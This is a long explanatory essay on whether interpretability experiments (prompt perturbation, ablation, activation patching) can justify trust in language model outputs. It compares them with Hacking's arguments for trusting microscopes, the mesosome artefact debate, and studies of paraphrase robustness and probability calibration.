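# Prompt perturbation, ablation and activation patching as grounds for trusting a language model's outputs

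## What is changed, what is read off and what trust would require

Prompt perturbation, ablation and activation patching are experiments on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In prompt perturbation, a researcher changes the model's input text and compares the outputs. Ablation removes the contribution of one part of the model. Activation patching replaces some of the numbers the model computes while processing one text with numbers from a run on a different text.

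Most of this work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer the computations of trained networks. The results also bear on what would make it reasonable to believe a model's answer when one cannot check it directly. Philosophers call this warrant and distinguish it from truth, since a lucky guess is true but unwarranted.

### From a prompt to the next word

A language model is a neural network made of many layers of simple units, with a numerical weight on every connection between them. During training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). An optimisation procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This stage often uses trillions of words of text (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*).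 Chatbots go through further training on sample conversations and on answers that people have ranked. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations, the vectors of numbers that the network computes while it processes each input, vary from prompt to prompt.

Given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", the program splits it into tokens and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. These vectors then pass through layers that contain two kinds of component, attention heads and feed-forward layers. An attention head moves information between positions. For every token, it computes how relevant other tokens are and mixes in information from them in proportion. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", an example from Millière and Buckner, a head can bring information about "class" to the position of "it". A feed-forward layer, often called an MLP (multi-layer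 perceptron), works on each position separately. Both kinds of component read the vector at a position and add their result back to it. An earlier Millière and Buckner paper, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (2024), compares the resulting stream of vectors to a memory that the heads read from and write to. Because the components' contributions are added together, it makes sense to ask what the output would have been without one of them.

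After the last layer, the network turns the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total gives the probabilities, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit for "Paris" exceeds the logit for "Rome" by 4, the model gives "Paris" about 55 times the probability of "Rome". The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

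### The three interventions

Prompt perturbation means changing the input text in a controlled way and comparing the outputs. It does not alter the model's internals, but it is still an intervention, and *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) formally treats it as one. In a common test from linguistics, researchers give a model "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is". A system that simply matches the verb to the closest noun would favour "is", because "cabinet" is singular. Changing "keys" to "key" should reverse the model's preference, while changing "cabinet" to "cabinets" should not. In general, the output should change when a relevant part of the input changes and otherwise stay the same.

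Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to an average or to a value from an unrelated input. It is modeled on lesion studies in neuroscience, which link damage in a brain region to the loss of an ability. Ablation is imprecise because it can remove several kinds of information at once. When a network processes "The Colosseum is in", its activations carry the information that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that the sentence states a location. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that removing an activation will disturb the output if any of these matters. For a similar reason, Geiger and colleagues hold that ablation studies try to determine whether a model uses a concept but do not describe how.

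Activation patching means replacing an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from a run on another input. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes a form that takes three runs. The clean run uses "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations. The corrupted run uses "The Colosseum is in". The patched run uses the Colosseum prompt again, but with one component's activation taken from the clean run. If the model now outputs "Paris", the component carries something that distinguishes the two prompts. Components that handle what both prompts have in common do not show up, so the choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" finds components that deal with the landmark. Patching between "The Colosseum is in" and the Italian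 "Il Colosseo è dentro" finds components that deal with the language.

To put a number on the result, researchers often take the difference between two logits in each run and compute

effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

An invented example:

| Run | Logit for "Paris" | Logit for "Rome" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (Eiffel Tower) | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| Corrupted (Colosseum) | 12 | 13 | −1 |
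| Patched (Colosseum, one activation from the clean run) | 14 | 12 | 2 |

The effect is (2 − (−1)) / (4 − (−1)) = 3/5 = 0.6. The patch closes 60% of the gap between the corrupted run and the clean one, which shifts the odds from 2.7 to 1 for "Rome" to 7.4 to 1 for "Paris".

Several components along one route can each score highly, because a clean activation from a late layer already contains the results of earlier components that fed into it. The scores therefore need not sum to 1, and 0.6 is not the component's share of a total. Scores can also fall below 0 or above 1, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes. In the example, a patched difference of 5 would give 1.2. A difference can also hide which logit changed. If the patch had left "Paris" at 12 and lowered "Rome" to 10, the effect would again be 0.6, though the logit for the right answer would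 not have improved. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend looking at the individual logits because a patch that only damages the model can look like one that restores it.

What a patch tests also depends on its direction. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the clean ones were necessary to maintain it. If either of two heads can supply "Paris" alone, corrupting one changes nothing because the other still works, but restoring one brings the answer back. If the network needs both heads, corrupting one breaks the answer and restoring only one does nothing. Readers also need to check what a high score means in a given study. In *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for reward models (networks that score answers instead of writing them), a normalised effect of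 1.0 means the patch removes the model's preference altogether.

### Causes inside the model

All three methods rest on an idea of cause that the philosopher James Woodward worked out in 2003. It belongs to a family of theories in which causes are "handles or devices for manipulating effects", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* puts it. Millière and Buckner's 2024 paper states Woodward's view this way: X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or its probability, while every other variable in the system stays fixed. For example, a falling barometer precedes a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand brings no rain, so the barometer does not cause the storm.

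Neural networks suit this account unusually well. A neuroscientist can rarely change one thing in a brain and hold the rest still. In a network, setting a neuron to zero replaces exactly one equation with a constant, and *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) spells out the consequence for a network with no randomness inside it: once the input and the intervention are fixed, so are all the activations and the output. A researcher who sees the output change knows that the edit changed it. (Whether the edited network is still in a state that it would ever enter on ordinary text is another matter.)

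This evidence supports the claim that a component matters to the output, but people usually want to conclude more from the experiment. They may want to claim that the model represents a certain thing, such as the location of a landmark, or that the output tracks a fact in the world, meaning that the output would change if the fact changed and stay the same if only irrelevant things changed. Each of these further claims needs its own evidence.

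In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions to examine how far the evidence goes. Their running example is refusal, where a chatbot declines a harmful request. If the activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse, researchers can say that refusal can be decoded from that layer. They cannot say that the layer computes refusal, because something earlier in the network might drive both the activations and the refusal. If overwriting the activations changes the rate of refusal, researchers can say that edits at this point change refusal under the conditions tested. This does not show that they have found *the* refusal mechanism, and it gives no assurance about new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round refusals.

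The top rung of the ladder concerns single cases, such as what change would have made the model refuse a prompt it complied with. Joshi and colleagues regard claims about such cases as largely unverifiable without further controlled data. Their caution makes more sense when the edit is described in ordinary words, such as "if the model had classed the request as harmful", than when it is specified exactly. Anyone with access to the network can rerun the same prompt with an exact edit, but a description in words doesn't establish which change to the activations is meant, and different candidates may give different outputs.

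Controlling a model likewise does not show what it represents. Adding a suitable vector to the activations can reliably make a model more polite or more inclined to refuse. Joshi and colleagues argue that this shows only that the vector can control the behavior, because it may mix several concepts or work by a route that the model's ordinary computation does not use. In a pilot study, they collected 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supports. That judgment depends heavily on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes", and they attribute the result to the field's young vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings.

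Millière and Buckner draw on philosophical theories of mental content to set three conditions for saying that a model represents something. An activation must carry information about the thing, the model must use that information in later processing, and it must be possible for the activation to be wrong. Their example is grammatical number. A probe, a small classifier trained on the activations, reads off whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, and erasing that information disrupts verb agreement. When the model wrongly produces a plural verb after a singular subject, the researcher checks whether the probe classifies the subject as plural, then shifts the activation towards "singular" to see whether the verb changes to the correct form. If both happen, there is good though not conclusive evidence that the model misrepresented the subject. Meeting these demanding conditions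 is a real result, but because a representation can be wrong, showing that a model has one does not by itself show that it is accurate.

### From the inside of the model to a fact

Suppose a furniture company, Orvane, moved its head office from Lyon to Lille after a model's training texts were written. The model completes "Orvane has its head office in" with "Lyon". A researcher patches one activation from this run into a run on a rival company from Bordeaux and finds a normalised effect of 0.9, so the component matters. A probe reads the head-office city off the same activation for hundreds of companies. When she edits the activation until the probe reads "Nantes", the model outputs "Nantes", and where the model gets a company wrong, the probe usually reads the same wrong city. She has a strong case, by the conditions above, that the model represents the location of the head office, but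 its answer for Orvane is still false.

If Orvane then moves back to Lyon, the answer becomes true, but it still does not track where the company is, because the model would have produced "Lyon" wherever the company had gone. Since the weights never changed, every patching and probing result is the same before the move, after it and after the return. No experiment confined to the model and this prompt could tell the three situations apart.

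The model may still have tracked the fact once. Had Orvane been in Lille when people were writing about it, the training texts would have given Lille as its location, and presumably the model would have too. Millière and Buckner accept that there is arguably an indirect causal link from the world through the training text to the network. But everything the researcher changed comes after that link, so her patches don't show whether it was sound or whether the model picked up "Lyon" from a careless article.

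Woodward's account can also cover this case if the fact itself is one of the variables. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, the quality of a restaurant's food influences the text of a review, which in turn influences the star rating a network predicts from it. Leaving out the intermediate variables gives a causal model with only two, the food quality and the network's output. Estimating the effect of food quality on the output requires information from outside the network about how the food varied.

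Ian Hacking, a philosopher of science, argued that people are right to trust microscopes without a theory of optics, because they can interfere with the specimen and check the image using unrelated methods. Can rewording prompts, removing components and patching activations give us the same kind of reason to believe a language model's outputs?

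## How microscopists came to trust what they saw

Hacking made his case in a 1981 article and again in *Microscopes*, a chapter of his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*. He accepted that microscopes had not always deserved trust. In 1800 Xavier Bichat, often regarded as the founder of histology (the study of tissues), would not allow one in his laboratory, and Hacking considers the ban perfectly sensible for its time. Lenses of the time focused red and blue light at different points, so a sharp red image lay on top of a blue smear. Their spherical surfaces also failed to bring all the rays from one point on a specimen back to one point in the image. As late as the 1860s, microscopists seriously debated whether the globules they saw in living material were part of it. The globules were artefacts, features produced by the instrument rather than the specimen.

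By 1983 biologists trusted much of what their microscopes showed. Hacking thought their confidence came mostly from what they did with specimens and instruments. Better lenses were part of the reason, but a sharp image can still be false, and hardly any biologists knew enough optics to satisfy a physicist.

### The needle, the dots and the grid

A biologist who wants to inject fluid into one part of a cell first makes a fine glass needle under the microscope. She watches the image as the needle jerks through the cell wall. Then she turns a screw on a plunger, which is large enough to see and handle without an instrument, and fluid oozes from the needle's tip. If she is clumsy, the cell wall bursts and she has to start again with another specimen.

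When a microscopist pushes a needle into a cell, the image changes as her hand moves, at the spot where she put the needle. A false outline produced by the lenses would not resist the needle and then burst. Hacking claims only that this kind of success reinforces the belief that the part of the cell is there as imaged. He also thinks people learn to see with a microscope by interfering with specimens. A beginner cannot tell a speck of dust from a fruit fly's salivary gland until he has started to dissect a fruit fly.

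Hacking's other main ground for belief is agreement between different kinds of microscope. His example comes from his first experience in a laboratory. Fairly low-power electron microscopes show small dots in blood platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot. Biologists call the dots dense bodies, which means only that they are dense to electrons and show up without staining. They guessed from the dots' movements and densities at various stages of development and disease that the dots might play an important part in the blood. But the electron microscope itself might have been producing the dots.

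To find out, the researchers fixed slices of platelet on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square and took electron micrographs. They picked out slices with striking arrangements of dots and prepared them for a fluorescence microscope, which forms its image from light that the specimen re-emits at a different wavelength. Using the letters, they found the same part of the same cell again and saw the dots in the same arrangement. Richard Skaer, Hacking's mentor, had expected to prove that the dense bodies were artefacts, but he knew within five minutes of examining the finished micrographs that he was wrong.

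The transmission of electrons and the re-emission of light have almost nothing in common. Hacking says it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if they repeatedly produced identical arrangements of dots that were not in the cell. One can accept this without knowing what the dots are made of or what they do. But both microscopes examined the same slices, so any damage from slicing could have appeared in both images. The agreement does show, as Hacking concludes, that the dots are not an artefact of the electron microscope.

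The grid's makers draw it large in pen and ink, write a letter in the corner of each square, reduce the drawing photographically and deposit metal on the result. The finished disc is barely visible to the naked eye, but almost any kind of microscope shows the shapes and letters of the original drawing. Hacking says he knows that this image is true because people made the grid to be that way. He thinks anyone who doubted it would have to suppose that the manufacturing process had failed and that a dozen kinds of microscope, working on unrelated principles, all happened to show a grid anyway.

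Microscopists know the grid's structure in advance, so they can test an instrument on it before using it on something unknown. A microscope that passes can image metal lines of a certain size. It may still produce a misleading image of a living cell, which is wet, mostly transparent and easily damaged by the chemicals that make it visible.

### Using a microscope without a theory of it

Hacking concludes that people need theory to make a microscope but not to use one. Interference-contrast microscopes, for instance, put false fringes around objects. A theory of light explains the fringes, but users can learn from practice to disregard them. He points out that people rightly believed much of what they saw before anyone understood how microscopes worked. Early users assumed that microscopes worked by refraction, like a magnifying glass. In 1873 Ernst Abbe, a physicist at the Zeiss company,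 explained that the image depends on diffraction, the spreading of light as it passes fine structures.

Researchers used the field emission microscope to picture large molecules and at first believed they were seeing something like the molecules' shadows. They later learned that the images came from diffraction. They had been wrong about how the instrument worked, but they still regarded the pictures as correct.

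Even the first half of the slogan needs qualification. Hacking reports that in 1910 the best English microscopes, whose makers relied almost entirely on experience, could resolve detail at least as well as Zeiss instruments. But the phase-contrast microscope turns invisible differences in how a specimen refracts light into differences in brightness, and he thinks people could hardly have invented it without a wave theory of light.

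A biologist can compare two micrographs without calculating the path of a single ray, but the comparison is strong evidence only if the two instruments are unlikely to produce the same error. Somebody has to know that a shared error is unlikely, and in the case of the dense bodies that knowledge comes from physics. Hacking in effect grants this when he discusses the grid, since he says that people design such instruments knowing in principle how they will work. The user still doesn't need a complete theory of the image, or any theory of the cells under study.

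He also says that a clear understanding of most of the physics helps to convince people, though he gives it a relatively small part. In his view, agreement between microscopes is only one ground for belief and is never conclusive. Biologists need biochemistry to confirm that the structures they see have distinct chemical properties, and they need some conception of what the structures do. In March 1947 *Life* magazine printed an electron micrograph on its cover as the first photograph of the gene. Even if the picture was faithful, readers could not have known from it that they were looking at a gene. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent later said that the title made no sense at the time, because nobody yet understood well enough what a gene was.

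### Coincidence as a likelihood ratio

Hacking says that no one in a laboratory actually goes through the argument from coincidence, because a glance at the micrographs settles the matter. Writing it out does show what it depends on. The evidence is that two images show the same pattern, and its strength is the likelihood ratio

LR = P(both show the pattern | the structure is there) / P(both show the pattern | it is not there).

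Suppose each process produces a given false pattern 5% of the time and, for simplicity, always shows a structure that is really there. One image then gives a likelihood ratio of 1/0.05 = 20. If the two processes err independently, both produce the false pattern in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases, and the ratio is 400. If they share a source of error, both can produce the false pattern as often as 5% of the time. At that limit the ratio is still 20, so the second image adds no evidence.

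The ratio multiplies the odds someone gave beforehand that the structure was real. A sceptic who starts out thinking the dots are 10% likely to be real gives odds of 1 to 9. For that sceptic, the invented numbers give the following results.

| Evidence | Chance of the false pattern | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the dots are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image | 5% | 20 | 69% |
| Two images, unrelated errors | 0.25% | 400 | 98% |
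| Two images, the second repeating half of the first's errors | 2.5% | 40 | 82% |
| Two images, identical errors | 5% | 20 | 69% |

A great deal therefore depends on what "unrelated" means. In *Seeing Things*, the philosopher Robert Hudson complains that the notion of independence lacks clarity. Jacob Stegenga, reviewing the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, defends a definition by Elliott Sober, who compares instruments to witnesses. Two witnesses to the same robbery will usually agree, so their reports are not independent in every sense. Sober's definition requires that once we know whether the robbery happened, hearing one witness does not help us predict what the other will say. Two people who read the same false newspaper story do not meet this requirement, and neither does one person who tells the same story twice.

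This condition is hard to check because artefacts are seldom random. If a process scattered five false dots at random among a hundred possible places, its chance of hitting five places chosen in advance would be about 1 in 75 million, far below 5%. But if the preparation left deposits wherever the tissue was thickest, and both microscopes could detect them, the false dots would match exactly even though the two imaging processes had no physics in common. A researcher therefore has to consider every step from living cell to picture when asking whether two methods are independent.

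### Van Fraassen's objections

Hacking directed much of this argument against Bas van Fraassen, who holds that science aims at theories that are correct about what people can observe, meaning perceive without instruments. On his view, one can accept and use a theory of cells while remaining agnostic about structures that appear only under a microscope. Votsis (2025) reports in *Grounded Empiricism* that critics still object to this boundary because it excludes much of what scientists count as knowledge.

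Kusch (2015), in *Microscopes and the Theory-Ladenness of Experience in Bas van Fraassen's Recent Work*, sets out van Fraassen's 1985 replies to Hacking. One is that people may have calibrated the microscopes against each other. If technicians adjusted a new instrument until it agreed with an old one, the adjustment produced the agreement, and the two instruments do not provide independent evidence.

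That is a serious possibility, and how much it matters depends on what the technicians did. If they had tuned the fluorescence microscope until it showed the dots they knew from electron micrographs, the agreement over the dense bodies would be worthless as evidence. But tuning both instruments until the letters on a grid look sharp does not determine where dots will appear in a slice of platelet that nobody has examined, and Skaer was expecting the images to disagree.

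Van Fraassen also argues that the two microscopes could agree because similar mechanisms given the same specimen produce similar pictures, whether or not the pictures are accurate. This misses part of Hacking's point, since he chose his example because the mechanisms are not similar. But it does identify a gap, because two instruments could respond to something real in the specimen and both get its shape wrong, perhaps by showing a solid dot where there is a ring. Agreement is therefore better evidence that something is there than that it looks like its image.

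Van Fraassen objects that Hacking's argument of the grid is circular. Hacking trusts the microscope's image because he knows that the photographic reduction preserved the drawing. But, as Hacking says himself, part of the evidence that it did is how the grid looks under a microscope.

One could try to avoid the circularity by reducing the drawing in small steps and checking each one by eye. But once the letters are too small to read, one has to assume that the process still works as it did before, and van Fraassen need not accept that. One could instead argue that if the reduction had distorted the drawing, many different microscopes would be very unlikely to restore the original letters by accident. That is good evidence by ordinary standards, but it is the argument from coincidence again.

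Kusch thinks van Fraassen's replies are sound, but notes that they did not persuade most readers, including Hacking. Van Fraassen did not answer the argument from the needle. When he returned to the subject in 2001 and 2008, he compared microscope images to reflections and rainbows. We can compare a tree's reflection in water with the tree itself, but we have no such check for a structure that appears only under the microscope, so he leaves open whether its image copies anything. Paul Teller had objected that a microscope user sees the tiny hairs on a single-celled paramecium, not a picture of them. Van Fraassen answered that this impression changes as soon as someone projects the image onto a wall.

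He wants only to show that agnosticism about microscopic structures is coherent, and he does not claim to refute people who believe in them. He leaves open that a biologist who accepts dense bodies because of the micrographs may be entirely reasonable.

### Is it an inference to the best explanation?

Inference to the best explanation is the step from "this would explain the facts best" to "this is true". Some philosophers reject it when the conclusion is about something unobservable, and Hacking denies using it. He argues that attributing the arrangement of dots to some unknown kind of thing hardly explains it, and that there is no theory of dense bodies whose successful predictions need explaining. The question is only whether the dots belong to the specimen or to the physical system that produced the picture.

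Many critics have not accepted the denial. Sidzińska, in *A Pragmatist Interpretation and Defense of Entity Realism*, names several who find an inference to the best explanation in Hacking's wider position, entity realism. It says that anything experimenters can use to affect other things is real, even if current theories about it are false. Hacking came to this view when a friend told him how physicists change the electric charge on a ball of niobium by spraying it with electrons or positrons.

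In *What is Hacking's Argument for Entity Realism?*, Miller compares five readings of the argument. Miller thinks it is viable to read Hacking as arguing that the existence of electrons best explains why experimenters who use them succeed, even though Hacking refuses to believe in electrons merely because they explain phenomena.

Sidzińska replies that the critics treat knowledge as correct representation, whereas Hacking follows the pragmatist John Dewey, who held that people show knowledge by acting successfully. Physicists who design a machine around electrons have already accepted them, so they do not infer afterwards that electrons exist. This is a fair account of how experimenters behave, but it is less help to a biologist deciding whether to report that dense bodies exist, because she wants to know whether that statement is true.

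Stating the argument as a likelihood ratio makes the dispute somewhat less contentious. The calculation relies on an estimate of how often two images would match if the dots were not there, rather than on a judgment about which explanation is most satisfying. That estimate depends on a list of the ways the images could be wrong. If the list omits a shared source of error, the figure of 0.25% is far too low. The critics are right that this is an inference, but it is much narrower than the argument that science as a whole must be true because it works.

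### Successful manipulation of things that are not real

Axel Gelfert raised a different difficulty in 2003. When an electron in a semiconductor leaves a place that electrons normally fill, a neighbouring electron can move in, and the vacancy then moves the other way. Physicists call this vacancy a hole. It is a quasi-particle, which means it behaves in some ways like a particle although no such particle is there. As Sidzińska reports, Gelfert points out that experimenters can give quasi-particles a spin and inject a current of them across barriers between thin films. Quasi-particles therefore pass Hacking's test, but Gelfert concludes that "they ain't real".

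The history of science offers similar cases. Hasok Chang describes how the chemist Georg Ernst Stahl transformed materials and thought he was doing so by adding and removing phlogiston, which nobody now believes exists. Count Rumford used mirrors and cones to manipulate what he took to be rays of cold. Miller discusses a case from Margaret Morrison, in which physicists used quarks to study another property of matter before they were convinced that quarks existed. Quarks turned out to be real, but the physicists did not need to believe in them to use them successfully.

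Sidzińska answers that something real must have produced the effects, even if the experimenters described it wrongly. In the nineteenth century Ignaz Semmelweis reduced deaths from childbed fever by having doctors wash their hands. He thought the doctors were carrying "cadaveric particles" from corpses to women in labour. He had no theory of infection, but he was removing something real, which we now know was bacteria.

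Her answer saves the argument by weakening its conclusion. Successful manipulation shows that something is there and responds, but not what that thing is. This matters little for the needle, since the biologist claims little more than that part of a cell lies at a certain place and that she can inject fluid into it. It matters more when the claim depends on the description. Stahl manipulated his materials successfully but was wrong that they contained phlogiston.

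### The bacterial mesosome

Electron microscopists reported a bag-shaped piece of membrane, the mesosome, inside gram-positive bacteria. Hudson (2003), in *Mesosomes and Scientific Methodology*, dates the supposed discovery to the 1950s and 1960s and its retraction to the late 1970s and early 1980s. For about 15 years, microscopists took images of specimens prepared in various ways as evidence that the mesosome existed, and on a simple reading of the argument from coincidence, it should have been real.

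Microscopists of the period had to prepare a living bacterium before placing it in an electron beam. They usually fixed it with a chemical such as osmium tetroxide, removed its water and cut it into thin slices, and any of these steps might disturb a membrane. Freezing also holds a cell still, and if it happens fast enough, the water sets around the cell like glass instead of forming ice crystals.

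Nanninga (1971), in *The Mesosome of Bacillus subtilis as Affected by Chemical and Physical Fixation*, studied how the fixation method affected mesosomes in one species, and other researchers counted mesosomes in fixed and unfixed cells. The titles of papers cited in Hudson's *Mesosomes* (1999) show how opinion changed. A 1975 review called mesosomes organelles, or working parts of the cell. A 1976 paper asked whether they were "real structures or artifacts", and a 1981 paper called them "method dependent artifacts". Freezing had not exposed the mistake immediately, since two 1968 papers describe mesosomes in cells that researchers had frozen and broken open.

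Invented numbers can illustrate how so much agreement can mislead. Suppose that five preparations all show the mesosome and that each would show it falsely 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, the likelihood ratio in favour of a real mesosome is 20⁵, or 3.2 million. If all five disturb the membrane in the same way, the ratio is 20, the same as for one preparation. Then someone examines a rapidly frozen specimen, in which a real mesosome would fail to appear only 1% of the time, and finds none. This divides the ratio by 100. Starting from even odds, a microscopist who believes the five preparations are independent now has odds of 32,000 to 1 in favour of the mesosome and will suspect the freezing. One who knows that the preparations share an error has odds of 5 to 1 against the mesosome.

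Philosophers call a result robust when several independent methods support it. In 1993 Nicolas Rasmussen argued that robustness had failed in the case of the mesosome. According to Sylvia Culp's summary in *Defending Robustness* (1994), he held that microscopists did not use robustness to decide between conflicting observations, and that they were caught in what the sociologist Harry Collins calls the experimenter's regress. In his view, they needed a preparation that preserved the cell to find out whether mesosomes existed, but they had to know whether mesosomes existed to tell whether a preparation preserved the cell.

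In *Defending Robustness*, Culp replies that Rasmussen had read too little of the research literature. She argues that the more robust body of data eventually went against the mesosome, and that microscopists used robustness to identify it as an artefact and were justified in doing so. Hudson disagrees with both. He argues that microbiologists reached the right answer by "reliable process reasoning", in which researchers rely on a process they have good reason to think reliable and do not count how many others give the same result. In his later book he goes further and says that researchers can safely ignore the less reliable methods.

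In his Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article, Stegenga objects that this throws away evidence. If one small randomised trial found that a drug lowered the risk of death by 2%, and ten large but less rigorous studies found that it raised the risk by 1%, a doctor would be foolish to look only at the trial. He thinks the mesosome shows that robustness is useful but fallible.

The invented numbers are consistent with much of what both Culp and Hudson say. The frozen specimen counts for more than the other five together because it would so rarely miss a real mesosome, as Hudson argues. But further methods with different weaknesses would still make the verdict more secure, as Culp maintains. The circularity Rasmussen describes is a more serious problem, and escaping it requires a reason to trust a preparation without appealing to mesosomes. Rapid freezing can be trusted on such grounds because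 it stops the molecules in a cell from moving before any chemical fixative can act on them.

That reason comes from the physics and chemistry of the preparation, so a user needs more theory than Hacking's slogan implies. Microscopists could ignore much of the optics but had to consider what their chemicals did to a membrane. They knew which object was the specimen and which was the instrument, but it is not obvious which of these a language model is.

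## Rewording the question and changing the facts in it

The model's input text is the easiest part of the experiment to change. The answer should stay the same when a researcher rewords a question without changing its facts, and it should change when she changes a fact but keeps the rest of the wording.

Suppose the question is "A train leaves Leeds at 14:10 and the journey takes 35 minutes. When does it arrive?" The right answer is 14:45. For one test, she rewords this as "What is the arrival time of a train that sets off from Leeds at 14:10 on a 35-minute journey?" For the other test, she keeps the original wording but changes the departure time to 14:25, so the answer should become 15:00. Each cell of the table describes a program that would produce that pair of results.

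| | Later train: answer becomes 15:00 | Later train: answer stays at 14:45 |
|---|---|---|
| **Reworded question: answer stays at 14:45** | Adds the journey time to the departure time | Outputs 14:45 for any question about a train from Leeds |
| **Reworded question: answer changes** | Adds the times correctly if the text opens with "A train leaves", and otherwise guesses | Outputs 14:45 if the text opens with "A train leaves", and otherwise guesses |

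A program that always outputs 14:45 will pass any number of rewording tests, because it does not use the times in the question. A program that adds correctly only after the words "A train leaves" will give the right answer for every departure time, as long as the researcher keeps her original phrasing.

A program can also pass both tests and still be wrong. If it read every departure time as an hour later than stated, it would output 15:45 for the original question, 15:45 for the reworded one and 16:00 for the later train. The answer would correctly stay the same after the rewording and move by 15 minutes for the later train, but someone would have to calculate the correct times to discover that all three answers were an hour too late.

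*Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) measures both properties in models that score how well a caption fits an image. It measures the average difference in score between a caption and its paraphrases, and how far the score falls when the caption names the wrong object, colour or number. A model that gave every caption the same score would do perfectly on paraphrases, but its score would not fall for a false caption.

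### A prompt is both specimen and setting

Rewording changes some answers. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), paraphrasing science questions lowered the accuracy of two small models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by 6 to 10 percentage points. Some answers went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, so the drop understates how many changed. For example, if 10 answers in 100 become wrong and 4 become right, 14 have changed but accuracy falls by only 6 points.

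*Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) reports that changes to a prompt's vocabulary and word forms consistently raised accuracy in tests of five models on 120 tasks. Other paraphrases of the same prompts sometimes made performance collapse.

When a reworded question gets a new answer, the researcher may have changed the question without noticing, or she may have changed how the model handles the same question. It is hard to tell which, because the prompt contains the facts the model is supposed to work on, and its phrasing also affects how the model works on them.

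*AlienBench* (2026), which has models describe imagined creatures on other planets, rewords its prompt in five ways. One version says that the creature "evolved" on its planet, which rules out a machine that somebody built or an animal that arrived from elsewhere. A model that gives a different description for this version might therefore be responding correctly to the new wording.

Researchers try to prevent this by controlling the paraphrases. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), the instruction for generating them forbids negations, and the answer options keep their original order. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) uses judges to check each rewrite for equivalent meaning, unchanged task constraints, natural English and a substantial change in wording. The researchers discard a rewrite if even one judge rejects it on one of these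 criteria. One accepted prompt describes rain falling on an unframed watercolour and on a spaniel in its waterproof coat. Across 262 matched prompts, the choices of four models showed no statistically reliable shift.

This is better evidence of stability than unchecked paraphrases could give. But a strict check may favour mild rewrites, and the study measured preferences between courses of action, so it doesn't show that the same models would answer factual questions consistently.

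Changing the order of a prompt's sentences avoids much of the difficulty of rewording them, because nobody has to judge whether a synonym has altered the meaning.

### Do a model's probabilities follow the evidence?

Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, applied both prompt tests to the probabilities that models give to their possible answers. Dixon wanted to convert these into probabilities that something is true of the world, such as that a patient needs urgent care. Those probabilities should depend on the evidence, not on how it is presented.

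In Dixon's illustration, a model reads a patient's record and gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45, "immediate escalation" 0.15 and "routine follow-up" 0.40. After a harmless rewording, the figures are 0.20, 0.40 and 0.40. "Immediate escalation" is now more probable than "urgent review", but their combined probability is still 0.60.

In this method, the researcher decides in advance which phrases express each state and adds up the probabilities of each state's phrases. She then divides each sum by the total for all the recognised phrases, so that the states' probabilities sum to 1. Finally, she fits a correction on practice cases where she knows the right probabilities, because a 0.60 probability of urgent wording need not mean a 60% chance that the case is urgent.

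The division can magnify small changes. Suppose urgent phrases have 0.12, routine phrases 0.08 and unrecognised text the remaining 0.80. Dividing by 0.20 gives 60% urgent and 40% routine. If a rewording shifts the raw figures to 0.10 and 0.10, the result is 50% each, so a change of 0.02 has become a change of 0.10. Dixon proves a general limit,

change after dividing ≤ 2 × (change before) / *m*,

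where *m* is the smaller of the two totals for recognised phrases, and a change is the largest difference in the probability of any set of outcomes. Here the limit is 2 × 0.02 / 0.20 = 0.20. In the main experiment, the recognised answers always had more than 99.9999% of the probability, so this source of error was negligible.

That experiment used 520 simulated scenarios with three possible states. Dixon knew the rule that generated the evidence and could therefore calculate the exact probability of each state. The scenarios served the same purpose as the lettered grid in microscopy, whose makers know beforehand what a correct image would show. The models were GPT-4.1-mini and one listed as GPT-4.0-mini, in versions from April 2025 and July 2024 respectively. Dixon ran each model five times on every scenario, fitted the correction on 240 scenarios, and kept 100 unused until the final test.

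On the untouched scenarios, the average error, measured as Jensen–Shannon divergence, was 0.039 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.037 for GPT-4.0-mini. This divergence is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and about 0.04 between a 50–50 split and a 77–23 split, using natural logarithms. The corrected probabilities were thus informative but far from exact. Dixon also gave each estimate an error range meant to contain the exact answer 90% of the time. The ranges contained it in 94% of cases for GPT-4.1-mini and 90% for GPT-4.0-mini.

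Smaller experiments then changed the prompts.

| Change to the prompt | Desired result | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.0-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Estimate stays within a margin set in advance | 93.8% of runs | 100% of runs |
| Evidence moved ahead of the definitions of the states | Estimate stays within the same margin | 70.8% of runs | 81.3% of runs |
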